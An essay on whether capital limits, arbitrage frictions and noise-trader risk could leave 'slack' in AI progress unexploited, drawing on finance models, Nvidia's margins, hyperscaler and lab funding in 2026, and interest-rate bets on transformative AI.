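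History contains both patterns. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten large, well-documented leaps, each worth at least a century of progress at the earlier pace. One was in the time needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships, but this didn't shorten the crossing until one could fly the whole way. Other leaps mattered less. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, six times higher than anything people had launched before, but it achieved little militarily. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so its count overstates how common they are. Nuño Sempere, commenting on the published debate, tried to correct for this and got a rate of 24%, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%.

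In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single project to build human-level AI passed $50 billion, an onlooker should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. He thought total spending of around $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Five years later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter. That money came from many buyers with many projects, so it does not exactly meet his test, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI below the final threshold attracts little investment. The revenue cannot rule out a higher threshold, however, and Yudkowsky never claimed that systems below the threshold would earn nothing.

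### Nvidia's markup

One of the few disagreements in the debate that later events could test was also about Nvidia. Christiano thought Nvidia sold its chips at a tenfold markup, even though Google's own chips were at most slightly worse. Yudkowsky said this did not sound like the kind of world Christiano's views would predict. Christiano replied that the market had been too small to attract serious rivals, and predicted that competition would reduce the markup. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI.

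He had invested on this view, moving most of his Nvidia holding into other chip companies over the previous year. Those companies rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%, and he said he liked the bet even more for the next year. He proposed measuring Nvidia against TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Yudkowsky made no prediction and warned that comparing two stocks would be noisy.

A markup can be read, roughly, from a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sold. If the price is m times the cost, then

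gross margin = 1 − 1/m,

so a tenfold markup means a margin of 90%. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which makes m about 4. In Nvidia's accounts for the autumn of 2021 the margin was about 65%, or a price nearly three times the cost.

The margin has therefore grown since Christiano predicted that the markup would shrink. Part of the growth may come from a change in what Nvidia sells. Graphics cards for gamers made up nearly half of its revenue in 2021, and data centres make up about 93% now. These figures also don't test his tenfold estimate, because Nvidia's costs include memory, networking and complete racks of equipment as well as chips. But data centre revenue more than doubled in a year, a time when rivals should rush to compete under his theory, and Nvidia still charged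 about four times its costs. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing, lists an expected margin of 71–72% for the following quarter, which may be a first sign of pressure. At that margin, the price would still be about three and a half times the cost.

The bet on shares also went badly. Between the debate and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's quarterly profit then doubled again in the year to October 2026, to $65.3 billion. Profits alone do not show which shares did better in 2026, because share prices respond to how far results differ from investors' expectations.

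Christiano's mistake supports Yudkowsky's broader claim that a huge and obvious opportunity can go unexploited for years. Even Google still buys from Nvidia. The filing summary lists Google's cloud business among the companies already receiving Nvidia's newest system. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in the quarter. They had the best chance of replacing Nvidia but were still its largest source of revenue.

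A markup is not slack, however, because labs are already using the chips. At a price four times the cost, a lab that spends $10 billion gets chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Halving the price would let it buy twice as many, but only if factories could produce them. Where factories are already at their limit, the high price mostly affects who gets the chips and who keeps the profit. The markup then holds back AI by a fairly steady amount, much as a fee holds back a trader. If a rival broke Nvidia's lead, prices could fall within months, but the supply of chips would grow only as fast as companies could build new factories.

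## Capital constraints and who funds AI development

Christiano's half-price system needs $5 billion in funding. A lab may know how to build it but lack the money, while investors cannot tell whether the lab is right. Shleifer and Vishny modeled this problem for fund managers in their 1997 paper, which also describes the Bund trader who ran out of cash.

### Judged by past returns

The model follows a single asset through three periods. In period 3, the asset's fundamental value, V, becomes known and the price equals it. Before then, noise traders, who act on sentiment or error, undervalue the asset by S and spend only V − S on it. Arbitrageurs know V from the start, but they manage money for investors who do not. These investors also don't understand the trading strategy, partly because arbitrageurs hide it from imitators, so they judge arbitrageurs only by past returns.

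There is one unit of the asset, so its price is the total that people spend on it. In period 1 the arbitrageurs have funds of F1 and invest D1 of them, which gives

p1 = V − S1 + D1.

In period 2 the noise traders may come to their senses, and the price then rises to V. If they become more pessimistic instead, the asset is a better bargain than before, and the arbitrageurs put in everything they have left:

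p2 = V − S2 + F2, where F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1).

The term in brackets is the fraction of its price that the asset has lost, so D1(1 − p2/p1) is the arbitrageurs' loss. The number a describes how investors respond to this loss. When a = 1, they leave the remaining money invested, and when a is above 1, they withdraw some of it. Funding is performance-based because F2 depends on the last return and not on the next one.

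Shleifer and Vishny work through a case with V = 1, F1 = 0.2, a = 1.2, S1 = 0.3 and S2 = 0.4. If the arbitrageurs invest all their funds at the start, the first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. When the noise traders' error grows to 0.4, the price and the funds drag each other down, because a lower price means a bigger loss and smaller funds mean less buying. Combining the two equations gives

p2 = 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.2 × (1 − p2/0.9),

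so p2 = 0.7636 and F2 = 0.1636. Of the 0.0364 that the arbitrageurs no longer have, 0.0303 is their trading loss and 0.0061 is money that investors took out.

Somebody who buys at 0.9 and waits for period 3 earns 11%. At 0.7636 the same wait earns 31%. Yet the arbitrageurs, who held 0.222 units, can now afford only 0.214, so they sell when the opportunity is best. The result depends heavily on the investors:

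| What investors do after the loss | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Units held (0.222 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it (a = 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| Leave the rest alone (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw as much again (a = 2) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |

The noise traders' error grows by 0.1 in every row. The price falls by 0.1 if investors replace what the arbitrageurs lost, and by 0.18 if they withdraw that same amount.

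The investors in this model are rational, but they cannot tell whether a bad year came from random error, noise traders growing more confused, or an incompetent manager. If they knew that all managers were equally able, they would see a loss as bad luck and expect better returns afterward.

Arbitrageurs can protect themselves by keeping some cash in reserve. In the example, they invest everything as long as the chance of a further fall is below 35%. At 50%, they hold back about 13% of their funds, which lowers the first price from 0.9 to 0.874. If the fall then comes, the price drops to 0.777, slightly above the 0.764 it would have reached had they invested everything. The fear of running out of money therefore lowers the asset's price from the start, even if investors never withdraw anything.

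### Slow-moving capital

Convertible bonds are a good test of this theory. They are corporate bonds that the holder can exchange for shares, and traders can work out what one should cost from the prices of the shares and other securities. In *Slow Moving Capital* (2007), Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino studied what happened when investors withdrew their money from the hedge funds that specialise in these bonds.

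In the first quarter of 2005, investors withdrew more than 20% of the capital in convertible bond funds, apparently because returns in 2004 had been low. The funds sold bonds to repay them, prices fell, the funds lost money, and more investors left. By the end of the year, 28 large funds that had started with about $40 billion of convertibles had sold 35% of them. The typical bond traded 2.7% below its theoretical value in mid-May, the largest discount since 1998. The funds typically borrowed heavily to buy the bonds, which magnified their losses, and they lost 7.2% between January and May.

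The discount was widest around the deadlines for investors to give notice of withdrawal. The riskiness of the shares and the companies' creditworthiness had hardly changed. Both facts suggest that a shortage of money caused the discount. Prices recovered in 2006.

Multistrategy hedge funds should have bought the cheap bonds, because they can move money between markets. Mitchell and colleagues found 27 that already owned convertibles and knew how to trade them. Their combined holdings had grown 36% by the end of 2005, but a single fund accounted for most of the increase, and more than half of the 27 had cut their holdings by the autumn of 2006. Two large funds reportedly replaced their convertible traders after losses, so senior managers had apparently treated their own staff the way outside investors treat a fund that loses money.

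Similar episodes had happened before. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost money on unrelated bets and had to sell its convertibles, which pushed them more than 4% below their theoretical value. In October 1987 the losses were in merger arbitrage, where traders buy shares in a company that has received a takeover offer and collect the difference between the market price and the offer if the deal goes through. The typical difference rose from 3.3% at the start of the month to 15.1% after Congress considered a ban on hostile takeovers and the stock market crashed. Eighteen Wall Street trading desks sold more than 12% of their holdings on 20 October, and they kept selling for the rest of the month even though the market had rebounded and Congress looked likely to drop the ban. Part of the 15.1% was fair compensation for the risk that deals would collapse, so 1987 is weaker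 evidence than 2005.

In each case it took months for enough new money to arrive. Mitchell and colleagues explain that outside investors could not tell bargains from bad management, and that keeping spare capital and skilled traders idle until a crisis is expensive. The few investors with cash available, briefly including Warren Buffett in 1987, did extremely well.

If waiting with ready money pays so well, arbitrageurs have a reason to arrange funding in advance. In Hombert and Thesmar's model, in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, arbitrageurs choose their funding before they begin to trade, so some have money even when investors know very little. The model predicts that funds with stable money will rebound more strongly after a bad period, because they can hold on to their positions, but that the rebound will be weaker when many rivals also have stable money. Hombert and Thesmar tested these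 predictions on hedge funds, some of which restrict withdrawals, and found the stronger rebound among funds with stable money.

Shleifer and Vishny anticipated this reply. They accepted that some hedge funds lock investors in for one to three years, but thought most investors would refuse for fear of being stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, American closed-end funds, whose investors can never withdraw, held $20.1 billion of shares, against $617 billion for ordinary mutual funds. Lenders can also demand repayment before the fund's investors are free to leave. Stable funding therefore weakens the 1997 result but does not remove it, and the size of the effect depends on how the arbitrageur raised the money.

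### From fund managers to AI labs

In AI, as in arbitrage, the people who know about an opportunity may not control the money needed to pursue it. Suppose the lab from the legal-test example spends its $10 million and an error in the training data ruins the run. Its researchers find the error and know that a second attempt would raise the score from 50 to 60. Its funders see only that $10 million is gone and the score is still 50. They have no good way to check the researchers' explanation, since an incompetent team could give the same one, and the lab may not want to share details that a rival could use. If the funders refuse to pay for another run, ten questions of slack remain unexploited.

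The rest of the model fits AI labs less well. When an asset's price falls, Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageur gets a better opportunity to buy, but also takes a loss that damages his record. A lab loses nothing when slack grows. If somebody publishes a better training method, the lab could build a better model, and its accounts would be unchanged.

The closest parallel is a fall in the cost of computing. A lab that borrowed to buy chips last year may find that new ones do twice as much work for the same price. Training is now cheaper, but the old chips are worth less as collateral. A lender might therefore refuse a new loan just when it would buy more computing power than before.

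Withdrawal on demand is the part of Shleifer and Vishny's model that fits AI developers least. Shleifer and Vishny noted that an operating firm is less exposed to forced selling than a fund, because only its creditors, not its shareholders, can demand their money back, and because its factories are much harder to sell than a fund's securities. They added that investors probably understand a downturn in an industry better than they understand a trader's losses. When margin calls forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell its shares in AI companies, those companies did not have to return any capital or stop training models.

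A lab's existing money is therefore fairly safe, but a lab that spends more than it earns keeps needing new money, and its investors can stop its growth by declining to invest again. Creditors can also demand repayment, so a company that pays for data centres with debt takes on some of the risk a hedge fund faces when its investors withdraw their money.

### Where the money comes from in late 2026

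Most of the money for AI computing passes through the hyperscalers, which until recently paid for it out of their own profits. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

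This investment is using up the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for such investment, was $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion the year before. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

The hyperscalers now borrow, and *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists this year's bond sales by company. Matt Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

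| $ billion | Investment, third quarter 2026 | Planned investment, 2026 | Bonds sold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 | about 99 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | about 80 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 | none |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | 25 |

Oracle, a smaller cloud company, sold another $25 billion. By Brill's count, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. They could repay the extra debt with little more than a year of the extra earnings, but they are spending those earnings on data centres.

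Other companies borrow for AI too. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that, by a Federal Reserve measure, debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion for the year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Companies have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun.

Meta's new data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how such a lease works. Fitzgerald reports that they will cost about $41 billion and that Meta has promised 20% of this, about $8 billion. Outside investors put up the rest, and Meta will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta gets the computing power without borrowing most of the money itself, and the investors rely on the rent. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England warned that such arrangements can obscure who bears the risk.

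The labs also raise money from their suppliers. Before Anthropic's IPO, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described a separate $26 billion sale of shares to investors including Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Most of these companies make chips or rent out computing power, so part of what they invest can come back to them as sales, which critics call circular financing.

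In terms of the 1997 model, suppliers have an advantage as investors because they understand the business. A chipmaker that knows how a lab uses its chips can tell an unlucky training run from a bad team better than a pension fund can, so it has less reason to pull out after a disappointing result. But a supplier's own income also depends on the AI boom, so if demand for AI fell, Nvidia and the labs would be short of money at the same time.

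The labs also raise money from private investors and, since November, from the stock market. Anthropic's last private round raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). Anthropic then announced on 26 October that it had filed for a public listing (Anthropic, 2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq index had its worst day in 19 months, and The Straits Times reported that investors were pressing for a lower valuation.

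Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in the largest flotation in history, above the $70–78 it first proposed. This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others may still claim, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), which cites CNBC. There were more than enough buyers at that price, and the shares closed their first day, 19 November, 17% higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

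### Who is still short of money

At their third-quarter pace, the four hyperscalers spend about $95 million an hour. The hypothetical $10 million training run would equal six minutes of that spending, and Christiano's $5 billion system a little over two days. Much of the equipment they buy serves paying customers, so the companies could not use all of it for research, but each could still afford a promising $5 billion system.

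Microsoft's latest plans suggest that it is short of physical computing capacity, and that more money would not immediately relieve the shortage. The company cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

Investors have started to object to AI spending at other companies. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after it reported its October results and said it would invest significantly more in 2027. It was the shares' worst day ever, and the company lost about $500 billion in value. Slower growth in its search business was one reason for the fall, so AI spending doesn't fully explain it.

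In 2026, the hyperscalers raised their investment plans as their free cash flow shrank. This is still consistent with performance-based funding, in which funders reward past results, because the results that investors watch most closely were excellent. Revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled, and Microsoft's cloud platform grew by 48%. The events of 2026 therefore cannot show what funders would do after a bad year.

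Frontier labs without a rich parent company depend more on outside money. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, says the AI giants need more investment because their revenue, though massive, is not keeping up with their spending. The Straits Times puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% in three months, and its commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion. Those commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can afford any single training run it is likely to want, but it can keep expanding at the planned rate only if its sales keep growing rapidly or investors keep funding it.

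Some of the promised computing power also depends on financing that Anthropic does not control. A company that builds data centres for a lab may have to borrow first, and its lenders are harder to satisfy than the lab's shareholders. 董 (2026), in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting on a record year for bond sales, says developers were paying up to 7.2% on data-centre bonds, even those rated investment grade. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to companies such as Meta, fell sharply in October as investors worried about its growing debts. A lab can therefore lose capacity because a developer's lenders back out, even if the lab's own shareholders are enthusiastic.

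Brill says that bond buyers increasingly prefer finished data centres to ones under construction, and want more collateral and stronger leases. His firm is keeping money in reserve because it expects better terms as more borrowers compete for capital. The arbitrageurs in the 1997 model also hold money back when they think an asset's price may fall further, and their waiting lowers the price. Similarly, if many lenders wait, developers will pay more to borrow and build less in the meantime, even though the lenders have the money.

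New labs probably struggle most with funding. Shleifer and Vishny expected investors to withdraw money fastest from young funds after a bad result, because those funds have no reputation to offset it. A start-up with an unproven training method is in a similar position. This constraint can delay an idea that only the start-up knows about, but it cannot do much to preserve visible slack, since any richer lab that reads about an idea can pay for the work itself.

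Researchers at a rich company may also lack the resources they need. A lab's managers decide which teams get chips, and a manager who cannot judge an idea may go by the result of the team's last experiment. Mitchell and colleagues' study of multistrategy funds shows that well-funded firms can turn away from a bargain in this way. But visible slack would survive only if every lab made the same mistake, which is much more likely if labs copy one another's judgement.

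### How fast the limit would ease

A shortage of capital can therefore delay the use of visible slack only if it affects all the rich labs at once, or if using the slack costs so much that even they have to raise money. These labs no longer need to raise money for single experiments and training runs in the low billions, but they do for a data-centre programme costing hundreds of billions, and improvements that come purely from greater scale depend on such a programme.

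Money can arrive suddenly. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, if the noise traders recover in period 2, the arbitrageurs' funds grow from 0.2 to 0.227, partly from profit and partly because investors add more. Shleifer and Vishny note that when prices recover in stages, each gain can attract money that speeds up the next. AI funding has followed this pattern, as strong sales increase a lab's valuation and let it raise larger sums. Anthropic's IPO, for example, brought in more than its last private round.

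Turning that money into capability takes longer. A hedge fund with new capital can buy underpriced bonds the same afternoon, whereas Meta will start renting its new data centres only in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, many under multi-year agreements. If a shortage of money had been holding back the whole industry, renewed funding would bring several years of faster progress as new data centres opened.

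A newly funded lab could move faster by renting chips that already exist. Suppose ten labs each train on 10,000 chips and one of them raises enough to rent all 100,000. Total computing power would not change, but the best model could improve sharply within months because a single training run could be ten times larger. But the other nine labs would have to give up their chips, and most large labs hold theirs under long contracts.

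A general funding freeze would also build up less slack than a freeze in a financial market does. Labs would still have their chips and could apply new training methods to them as they appeared, so slack would grow only in the improvements that need more chips. The exception would be a wave of bankruptcies that left data centres idle while creditors argued over them. Researchers elsewhere would keep improving their methods, and whoever eventually bought the chips cheaply could use several years of improvements at once.

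That outcome requires far more debt than the strongest companies carry today, but their need for outside money is growing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) expected outside funding, mostly debt, to cover about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years. Brill's firm forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Lenders will have the most influence over the pace of construction in the years between.

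## Noise-trader risk and the need to wait for others to agree

Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs can lose their funding when prices move against them. An arbitrageur who invests only her own money avoids that danger, but she can still lose money if she must sell before the price recovers, because the next buyers may be even more mistaken than the people she bought from. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that this risk alone can keep a price away from fundamental value, even when everybody knows exactly what the asset will pay.

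### Two assets with the same dividend

Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, every period. Anyone can turn a unit of the safe asset into one unit of goods and back, so its price is always 1. The supply of the risky asset is fixed. Because it pays the same dividend, its price should also be 1.

Traders live for two periods. They buy assets when young, then sell everything to the next generation when old and spend the proceeds. All dislike risk. A fraction μ are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price by an amount ρ. This error varies unpredictably between generations, with mean ρ* and variance σ². The other traders are rational and know how mistaken today's noise traders are, but they cannot predict the error of noise traders in the generation they will have to sell to.

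The price of the risky asset is then

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

where γ measures how much traders dislike risk. The 1 is fundamental value, and each of the other terms moves the price away from it:

- μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) is today's mood, which raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual and lowers it when they are gloomier.
- μρ*/r is the effect of their average optimism or pessimism over time.
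- 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²] is the discount that traders demand because they cannot predict the mood in which they will have to sell.

Suppose the dividend is 0.05, half the traders are noise traders, γ is 1 and σ is 0.1. Suppose also that noise traders are right on average and happen to be exactly right today, so both ρ* and ρ are zero. Then

p = 1 − (2 × 0.25 × 0.01)/(0.05 × 1.1025) = 0.909.

Nobody is making a mistake in this period, yet the risky asset costs 9% less than an asset with the same income. A rational trader who buys it earns a dividend yield of 5.5% instead of 5%. But if the next generation is one standard deviation gloomier, the price falls by 0.048, which cancels nearly all of her dividend. The extra half a percentage point just compensates her for that risk, so she does not buy enough to close the gap.

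| Average error (ρ*) | Spread of errors (σ) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.637 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.009 |

Doubling the spread of errors quadruples the discount. A little average optimism can cancel the discount, leaving the price close to fundamental value by accident.

Noise traders' moods affect prices more when they last. If 90% of each generation's error carries over to the next, the same spread of opinion makes the price seven times as volatile. Betting against the error also becomes less attractive, because the price will probably still be wrong when the trader has to sell. De Long and colleagues use this to explain how Japanese share prices could stay extraordinarily high between 1987 and 1989 although many investors recognised the anomaly.

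Noise traders may survive in this model, contrary to the economist Milton Friedman's argument that traders who make such mistakes lose money and eventually disappear. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the risky asset than rational traders do, so they collect more of its extra return and can earn more on average, though at greater risk. Their errors must affect the whole market, because if they made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, arbitrageurs could spread their bets and correct all of them.

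### Selling before the value arrives

The discount exists because every trader must sell before she has collected all the income the asset will pay. A trader who lived forever could short the safe asset at 1, buy the risky one at 0.909 and keep the difference. The dividends she received would always cover the dividends she owed, so she would never have to sell. De Long and colleagues show that even one such trader could push the price up to 1. Traders with long but limited lives also bring the price closer to 1, since dividends make up more of their return and they can choose a good moment to sell.

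A trader who could convert the risky asset into the safe one would not need a long life to profit from the price gap. If one generation suddenly learned how to do this, it would capture the whole gap immediately, whatever the next generation believed.

Closed-end funds offer some evidence for this. Their investors can get out only by selling to another investor, and the shares often trade well above or below the value of the fund's portfolio, as the Fundrise fund's did. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended closed-end funds trading 20–30% below the value of their assets, and warned that the discount might widen. When a fund announces that investors will be able to redeem their shares for the value of the portfolio, the discount narrows a lot. The portfolio has not changed, but investors no longer depend on what the next buyer will pay.

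### Using a model instead of selling it

An AI lab resembles the trader who can convert her asset. Suppose the company from the legal-test example spends $10 million to raise its model's score from 50 to 60, and law firms pay $14 million for the better answers. The company makes a profit whatever investors think about AI that year. It could also use the model for its own legal work and save money without persuading anybody. Customers have to find the model useful, but they can try it first, and they pay for work it does now, so they don't have to guess what somebody else will pay for it later.

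Noise-trader risk therefore cannot explain why a lab would not build a profitable improvement that it can fund itself. But a lab also relies on investors, staff and lenders, many of whom do have to sell something.

A lab that needs a new funding round is the clearest case. Suppose a lab is worth $10 billion, divided into 100 million shares, and knows of an improvement that would cost $1 billion and bring in $1.25 billion. If it can pay out of revenue, its owners gain $250 million. If it has to sell new shares, the outcome depends on their price:

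| Price per new share | New shares sold | Existing owners' stake | Value of that stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (true value) | 10 million | 90.9% | $10.23 billion |
| $80 | 12.5 million | 88.9% | $10.00 billion |
| $50 | 20 million | 83.3% | $9.38 billion |

Below $80, the owners are better off leaving the improvement unbuilt, although it is as profitable as before. This can happen even when investors are well informed. A venture fund that has to return money to its backers in a few years may believe in the lab and still pay only $50, because it fears what buyers will offer when it sells. If investors feel the same way about every lab without its own income, all of those labs may pass up the improvement at once. A lab with a rich parent company could still build it.

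Staff who receive shares as part of their pay face a similar risk. A researcher with most of her wealth in one company can't spread that risk, so she may value $1 million of volatile shares at much less than $1 million in cash. The lab then has to grant her more shares or pay her in cash. If investors become pessimistic, the lab may lose the people who know how to build the improvement.

Lenders can usually wait for repayment, so they depend less on resale. But data centres often take longer to pay for themselves than their loans last. If a developer takes out a five-year loan to build a data centre that needs fifteen years to pay for itself, it must find a new lender in year five, and today's lender will charge for the risk that nobody will want to lend then.

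Public trading exposes a company's share price to investors' moods every day. De Long and colleagues argue that the company bears the cost, because buyers pay less for a security when they worry about its future price. They expect noise traders to be most confused about assets with uncertain payouts far in the future, and an AI lab fits that description well. Dividends could make such shares look safer, but a lab that needs its cash for chips can hardly pay them. An earlier version of the paper, *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (1987), suggested that taking a firm private may raise its value by removing it from "the whims of the market". Private ownership protects a lab less if it has to keep raising money, because each round exposes it to investors' current mood.

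A permanent discount on AI shares raises the cost of capital by a steady amount, which would keep labs a fairly constant distance behind what is possible. Swings in sentiment would instead concentrate funding in certain years, because labs would postpone projects when investors were pessimistic and start many of them when confidence returned. New data centres would still take years to build.

### Betting on AI through interest rates

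An investor who expects powerful AI soon but does not run a lab has to bet through financial markets, where she usually depends on other people changing their minds. In *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking for such bets in long-term interest rates. They discussed "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

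Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders become scarce and real rates rise. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

real rate = δ + θg

where δ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, g is expected growth, and θ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

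Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty. They assumed that the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. After that, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. Their results depend mainly on when the AI arrives:

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 3.9% |
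| 45% by 2043 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 15.8% |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or bond investors were making an enormous mistake. They estimated that if rates ought to be three percentage points higher, traders could make about $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise.

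There is stronger evidence that real rates respond to expected growth than to extinction risk. In four countries with inflation-linked bonds, high real rates tended to come before high growth, although the observations are few and overlap. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, added forecasts from 89 countries and again found that higher expected growth raises real rates. For extinction risk, they had to rely on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

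Their estimates also show that only a strong belief in early AI could be detected from rates. A 10% chance of such AI by 2043 adds half a percentage point, but rates had risen by two points during 2022, which the authors attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

Long-term rates also depend on who is obliged to buy bonds. Chow and colleagues cited a 50-year British inflation-linked bond that sold in 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%. But Gromb and Vayanos describe how British pension funds bought large amounts of such bonds after a 2004 law required them to value their liabilities using the bonds' yields. By January 2006, the bond maturing in 2055 yielded 0.48%, compared with a historical average of about 3% for long-term real rates. The funds were protecting themselves against the new rule, so their purchases were not evidence about growth in the 2050s.

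### Profits that arrive too late

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a person can be right about AI and still have no way to profit from the bond market. He imagined a bond trader who takes the risk of a sudden AI catastrophe seriously but expects most people to keep saving as usual, so that rates will not rise in time. If she bets on the catastrophe, she will either die in it or be fired for a silly trade when it does not come, so she does nothing. Anyone who placed the bet earlier, hoping that people like her would follow, makes no money either. Another reader compared the early investor to someone left "holding the bag" when a belief stops spreading.

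This noise-trader risk has a deadline. In most trades, a patient investor can wait longer for others to agree with her. Here, the event that proves her right may also kill her or make her so rich that the profit hardly matters, so she needs others to agree before it happens. The sooner she expects the event, the less time other investors have to agree with her.

Waiting is also expensive. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. A trader on LessWrong found that borrowing the fund's shares to sell them short cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. At 5%, nine years of fees would use up about three-quarters of the gain from that fall. The same trader later spent nearly two months trying to bet on short-term interest rates in December 2032 instead, and concluded that nobody was paying attention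 to that contract. A reader who had traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that his colleagues never discussed AI-driven growth, and that traders in the market rarely look more than a year or two ahead.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that rates might first move the wrong way and force an investor out, and that the market might never correct itself if a hostile AI took over overnight. But they argued that anyone who refuses the bet for the second reason must believe both that takeoff will be very sudden and that markets will not reflect it until the end. In a later comment they added that the objection is too broad, because every bet against a wrong price relies on other people eventually correcting it. They also noted that government bonds trade in some of the most liquid markets in the world.

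Their reply works well if AI develops gradually. Several years of visibly faster growth would raise rates while investors still had time to enjoy the profits. Christiano, who expects that kind of world, had written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. The reply is much weaker if Yudkowsky is right about a sudden takeoff, because the bet then depends on the same question that bond prices were supposed to help answer.

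Chow and colleagues also suggested a bet that doesn't require anyone else to agree. A person who expects AI to arrive soon can borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year, she expects to repay only half of an interest-free loan. Like a lab that uses its own model, she benefits directly and never has to sell. Lenders are hard to find, however, since hardly anyone offers large unsecured loans that last fifteen years or more.

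People with savings could instead spend them faster, but they may gain little from it. One reader considered someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years who learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. If savings earn no interest, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year instead of $100,000 for five years, then $91,000 a year if she survives. By the reader's measure of well-being, this improves her prospects by only about 0.5%. A slight dislike of changing her plans would be enough to stop her, and interest rates would then not reflect her beliefs.

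### Rates and AI shares since 2023

Betting on higher rates made money at first. The American 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2.5% in 2025. When rates reached a 16-year high, a reader of the post reported that a fund betting against long-term government bonds with borrowed money had gained more than 60%. Expectations about AI may have contributed to the rise in rates, but central banks were also fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so the rise is weak evidence for the theory.

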